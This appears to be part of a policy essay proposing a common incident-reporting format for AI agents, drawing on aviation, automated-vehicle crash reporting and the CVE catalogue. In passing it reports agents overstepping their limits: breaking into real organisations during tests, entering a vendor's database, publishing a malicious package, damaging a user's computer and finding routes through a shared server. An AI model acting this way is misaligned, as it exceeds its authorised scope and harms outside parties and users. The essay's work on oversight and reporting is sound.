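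The word "operator" is also a problem in this case, because a private user who sets an agent to work is loosely its operator, but is also the victim and the reporter. The form should allow the same name in all three fields without marking the user as responsible for the safeguards. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the computer was unusable. If the only copy of the trace was on that computer, the user would have lost it too, and the form should list its holder as "none".

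### Where the schema asks too much

The recovery group has eight fields for each affected system, so the 15 systems that ran the package would need 120 entries. Hugging Face would need 328 for its 41 production workers. The form should let reporters group systems with identical answers. For the package, one group for the vendor whose database the agent entered and another for everyone else would reduce the 120 entries to 16.

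**Some fields need an investigation that few companies could carry out.** Even METR relied on a sample of 30 agents to estimate how far one agent's orders had spread in the Hugging Face attack, so it would be unreasonable to require a complete list of who instructed whom. For large groups of agents, a sample and a description of how the investigators drew it should be enough. Most operators also cannot enter "tested" as the confidence value, because they cannot replay a run without the developer's help. "Suspected" is an adequate entry for them.

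**The severity field has no common scale.** OpenAI uses "critical" and "P0", Anthropic grades the behaviour in each transcript from green to red, and Agent Axiom's sample record uses "sev2". Until someone publishes a common scale, reporters should name the one they used, and registries should not add together ratings from different scales.

**A detailed record is hard to anonymise.** A public entry with the model's code name, the type of test and the time of discovery could identify the company without naming it. This hardly matters for companies that already publish under their own names. A confidential exchange such as SAFE would have to drop some fields from the public version or make them vaguer, for example by giving the quarter instead of the date.

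The core may still be too long. It has 16 fields, while FLARE-AI requires six and the AI Incident Database seven. CISA expects its form to take about 30 minutes, and the same time spent on the core would allow just under two minutes per field. That is enough to name the operator but not to list every credential an agent found. A company in the middle of an attack should send what it has and enter "unknown" for the rest, even if the first version contains little more than a time, an account name and a telephone number.

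## How companies could come to use one format

Nobody has to use the schema, and most companies would have reasons to leave parts of it blank. Other industries have faced the same reluctance. Pilots report their own mistakes confidentially, carmakers report crashes of automated vehicles because a regulator orders them to, and software companies publish numbered records of their own security flaws.

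### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines, according to *ASRS*, NASA's paper on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system grew out of the crash. Something similar happened in 2026, with much milder results, when agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each broke into a real organisation whose name matched, or nearly matched, a fictional target's.

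The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the reporting system but asked NASA to run it, because pilots were unlikely to confide in an agency that can suspend their licences. NASA deletes identifying details from each report and sends the strip with the reporter's name back to the reporter as a receipt. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

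Filing a report also protects the pilot. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

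Pilots often file reports to get this waiver, according to *NASA ASRS Reports* by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Wei and Heim note that the system has received over two million reports.

NASA has separate forms for pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, and its experts index the written accounts so that others can search them. It also sends warnings to the industry, and had sent about 4,000 by 2002. But NASA cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports of one mistake doesn't show that the mistake has become more common.

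The US railways copied the system with much less success. NASA runs their version too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. So having a trusted organisation hold the reports is not enough.

The biggest difference between aviation and AI agents is who needs protection. The FAA's waiver protects individuals with licences, but an AI company mainly fears lawsuits and bad publicity, which the waiver doesn't cover. NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, so a similar exclusion for AI might leave most break-ins unprotected. The aviation model therefore suits near misses best. Wei and Heim add that competition between AI developers discourages sharing, and that AI has almost no labour unions, which help run some of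 the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

The 10-day limit is worth copying, especially the words "should have been aware". If OpenAI should have recognised the problem when its staff saw the alert of 27 June, a similar limit would have expired on 7 July, four days before the first confidential data left Hugging Face.

### Crash reports by order

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or sets off an air bag. Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. A company that fails to report can be penalized up to $27,874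 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

All companies report crashes on the same web form, which uses narrow definitions. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A company that cannot answer a question must explain why. The reporting period starts when the company receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified it. Under a similar rule for agents, OpenAI's reporting period would have started as soon as anyone told it about the posts on the German wiki.

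The order has needed three amendments. Early versions required every company involved in a crash to report it, and required monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA dropped both requirements in 2025. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies also sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. The agency warns against ranking companies by their totals, because a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit data learns of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. The reports also leave out how far each company's cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. A count of agent incidents would have the same problems. For example, a laboratory that monitors all its agents will find more incidents than one that monitors a few.

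Agent incidents are also harder to notice than crashes, which leave damage and usually a witness. An agent's victims may notice nothing. The 30-second window has no obvious equivalent for agents, because a package that an agent publishes can run on someone else's machine long afterwards. NHTSA requires companies to pass on new information they receive, but not to look for it. The police may investigate a car crash anyway, but the operator may be the only one with the trace of an agent incident, so the rule would need to require the operator to investigate.

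NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation system, the written narrative, and whether the car was within its "operational design domain", the conditions it was designed for. The last is the closest equivalent to an agent's authorised scope. If an agent form copied this exception, companies could keep one of its most useful fields confidential.

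### Numbered software flaws

The CVE catalogue has assigned standard ID numbers to publicly known software flaws since 1999. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs it with government money, but several hundred organisations, including most large software companies, can issue numbers. Microsoft issued the number for EchoLeak, the flaw in its own Copilot.

Companies take part in the CVE programme because issuing CVE numbers lets them write the first description of flaws in their own products, and because customers' security tools search by those numbers. An issuer can reserve a number before it publishes anything, so the researcher, the vendor and other affected companies can all use it to refer to the flaw during the repair. If one flaw turns out to have two numbers, the programme withdraws one.

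Having many issuers spreads the work but makes totals unreliable. In 2024 Linux kernel developers began issuing their own CVE numbers and assigned thousands, many of them to bug fixes that would probably not have received one before. That year, the NIST database that adds severity ratings to CVE records fell thousands of records behind. In April 2025 the CVE programme almost lost its funding before CISA extended MITRE's contract, so a numbering system for agent incidents should have more than one funder.

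Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that existing disclosure systems don't fit agents. When a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, he says, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish. This is often true of the model's behaviour, but an event can have a number even if nobody can patch its cause. Agent incidents probably need one number for the event and another for the weakness behind it. The three break-ins involving duplicate names would then have separate event numbers but share one weakness number, so anyone who looked up the weakness would find all three.

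### Obstacles to sharing, with remedies

Legal liability is probably the hardest obstacle. The SAFE draft specifies that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and TinyFish points out that an opposing lawyer can demand the records a company keeps for others to learn from. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safe harbour modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. A survey cited by Wei and Heim suggests this would help, as 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

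But the safe harbour should not cover the trace, because the security vendor whose database Mythos 5 entered might then be unable to obtain the best evidence of what the agent took. The law should protect the report and any analysis written for it, but leave the underlying logs available to courts. A company might respond by keeping fewer logs, which Wei and Heim warn is a known reaction to the fear of lawsuits. The protection should therefore apply only if the company has preserved its logs.

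The protection should also apply only if the company has told the victims promptly. With a 72-hour limit, Anthropic would have lost its protection in the Philadelphia case because it took nine days to notify the police.

Trade secrets are easier to protect. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give details of training and model design only to governments, and share information about risks, harms and safeguards with other developers. NHTSA's procedure adds a useful check by requiring a company to bracket the exact words in the narrative that it considers confidential and justify the claim in writing. In the report on Mythos 5's malicious package, a company might be able to justify withholding the harness settings, but almost certainly not the package's name, the time of first contact or whether anyone revoked the stolen credentials.

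Personal data in traces needs more care, because removing identifying details can also remove useful facts. NHTSA removes the day from every date it publishes. If a registry did that to the Philadelphia case, readers would know only that the agent sent the tip in July and Anthropic found it in September, a delay of anywhere from 32 to 91 days. The registry should therefore calculate the delay (72 days) before it removes the exact dates. The trace itself can stay with its holder, and the report can include only a reference to it.

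Attackers may also learn from reports. Eurasia Review suggests confidential technical reports for regulators and affected operators, alongside public summaries. This works well when the lesson can be published without the dangerous detail. For example, advice to check that a fictional target doesn't share a real company's name helps testers and is of little use to attackers. Separating the two is harder when the lesson is the method itself, such as how agents got through OpenAI's shared server. A company can withhold the method until it has fixed the server, but it may never fully fix the model's tendency to look for such routes. A registry therefore needs to set a date for reviewing each withheld detail, so that temporary secrecy doesn't become permanent.

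Duplicate reports are a problem mainly for people who count incidents, while investigators often want several reports of the same incident. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System*, quotes NASA as saying that multiple reports give "a richer, fuller picture", and two pilots can't get protection from a single report. NHTSA now accepts one company's report per crash unless another company has materially different information. With agents, companies would normally have materially different information, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did when they had to compare their evidence to establish who was responsible.

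The best solution is for the developer, operator and victim to file separate reports under one incident number, each filling in only the fields it knows about. Matching the reports will be difficult at first. NHTSA links reports on the same crash partly through the vehicle's identification number, and the link can fail when that number is missing or wrong. A victim can't see any such number for an agent, so matching would have to rely on the key or account used, the address of the affected system and the exact time.

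### Four routes to a common form

An industry exchange could start soonest. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are not members of SAFE, but all four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with limits on how recipients may use it. If SAFE and the Forum adopted the same core fields, they could exchange records without merging.

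Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it. This gives companies a reason to join, but the rule should apply only to general lessons, because a police force or the owner of a small wiki has nothing to trade and still needs a warning. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as they take part in good faith. For the largest laboratories, the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the harm from an embarrassing report.

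A government form can reach companies that would never join an exchange, but each agency may write its own. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model, because it takes a single report of an oil spill or a railway accident and forwards it to the agencies concerned.

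Customers and insurers could spread a common format through their contracts, without new legislation. White House memoranda of 2024 required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies, though the next administration replaced those memoranda in 2025. A large customer could put the 16 core fields in its contracts, and an insurer could ask for them when a company renews its policy. These terms would be most useful for deployed products such as Replit's. They would probably not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test outside any customer's contract. Companies may also be less candid with insurers if each reported near miss raises their premium.

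Mapping existing forms onto one another is easiest, since nobody has to give up their own form. But fields with similar names may mean different things. The table compares the date fields that different forms would use for Mythos 5's malicious package.

| Form | Date it asks for | Entry for the package |
|---|---|---|
| Core record | Discovery | 24 July 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | 30 July 2026, the day of public disclosure |
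| California | Incident | Not disclosed |
| EU code | Start and end | Not disclosed |

Software that copied a date from one form into another would produce errors where the two forms define the date differently. A mapping between forms therefore needs to mark each pair of fields as equivalent, overlapping or unrelated. It can't supply information that no existing form asks for, such as the agent's authorised scope.

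### Compulsory and public, or confidential and voluntary?

The best argument for mandatory public reporting is that people at risk can't protect themselves from incidents they don't know about, and companies that choose what to publish will leave out some of the worst cases. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer data-breach complaints. The study is good evidence for making reporting mandatory and defining precisely what companies must report, but it is weaker evidence for making the reports public, because it concerns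 reports to officials.

The main argument for confidential voluntary reporting is that it can capture near misses, which are far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. A law requiring companies to report every near miss would be hard to enforce, since often only the people involved know that anything happened. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage, or if taking part in an exchange can itself trigger a legal duty to report. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum claims that its members' agreement has already led to concrete safety improvements but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works.

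These arguments mostly concern different events, so a country can adopt both systems. The law should require a report, with a short public version, when an agent enters another organisation's system without authorisation. Companies should send reports of near misses to a confidential exchange. Aviation already has both systems, and a report to NASA does not replace any report the law requires. To address the Forum's concern, the law could state that sharing a near miss doesn't start a legal deadline. Companies would still have to report a break-in, even if they had also described it to the exchange.

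### Who should hold the reports

Wei and Heim find that regulators usually run mandatory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers are better at winning voluntary reporters' trust. Regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make their own work look bad. Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive reports to have the legal authority to act on them, which NASA lacks. The two views are compatible if mandatory reports go to a regulator and voluntary ones go elsewhere.

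In the United States, NIST is probably the closest equivalent to NASA for collecting voluntary reports, because it has technical staff and doesn't regulate AI companies. But a federal rule also stops the FAA from using NASA's reports in most enforcement cases, and NIST would need something similar. NIST would also have to receive the reports without the NSA, whose involvement may put off foreign companies.

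SAFE's draft calls for independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. TinyFish objects that SAFE still has no independent organisation to hold the data. The Linux Foundation could host the exchange, but a private foundation can't promise to refuse a court order. Whoever holds the reports should collect as few traces as possible, because a central store of traces would be valuable to attackers and opposing lawyers.

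### Numbers first, traces last

The format could arrive in three steps.

| Step | What changes | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifiers and definitions | Each event gets one number, and forms mark which of their terms match | NIST and the OECD; SAFE and the Frontier Model Forum; the AI Incident Database |
| 2. Core record | Reports use the same 16 fields | Developers and operators; the EU, California and New York; large customers and insurers; legislators, for the safe harbour |
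| 3. Trace references | Reports identify the trace, its holder and its hash | Companies that build harnesses or host agents; technical standards bodies |

Companies could start using shared incident numbers and definitions without a new law. Several organisations could issue the numbers, as they do for software vulnerabilities under CVE, and victims should be able to request one without knowing whose agent was responsible. If Hugging Face had obtained a number by 16 July, OpenAI could have filed its own account under the same number on 21 July. The definitions need to cover the few terms that most affect incident totals, such as "near miss", "discovery" and "source of the instruction".

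Developers could begin the second step by putting the core fields at the top of the disclosures they already publish. Before a government requires the fields, two teams should separately fill them in for the same ten or so past incidents and compare the results. Before NHTSA's order took effect, a trial like this might have shown that companies would confuse driver assistance with automated driving. An article in Eurasia Review says that only the largest laboratories may be able to afford careful reporting, and suggests common templates to reduce the cost. Small operators could also start with the short user report and leave the rest to the developer.

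Users will also need a simple way to report incidents. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. The company that sells an agent will often hear of an incident first, so it should include a field for the session identifier in its complaint form and pass the identifier on to the developer.

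The third step will take longest, because the proposed trace formats are still drafts and companies will have to change their software. But companies should start keeping records of tool calls, permissions and versions during the first step, so that reports can refer to them when the format is ready.
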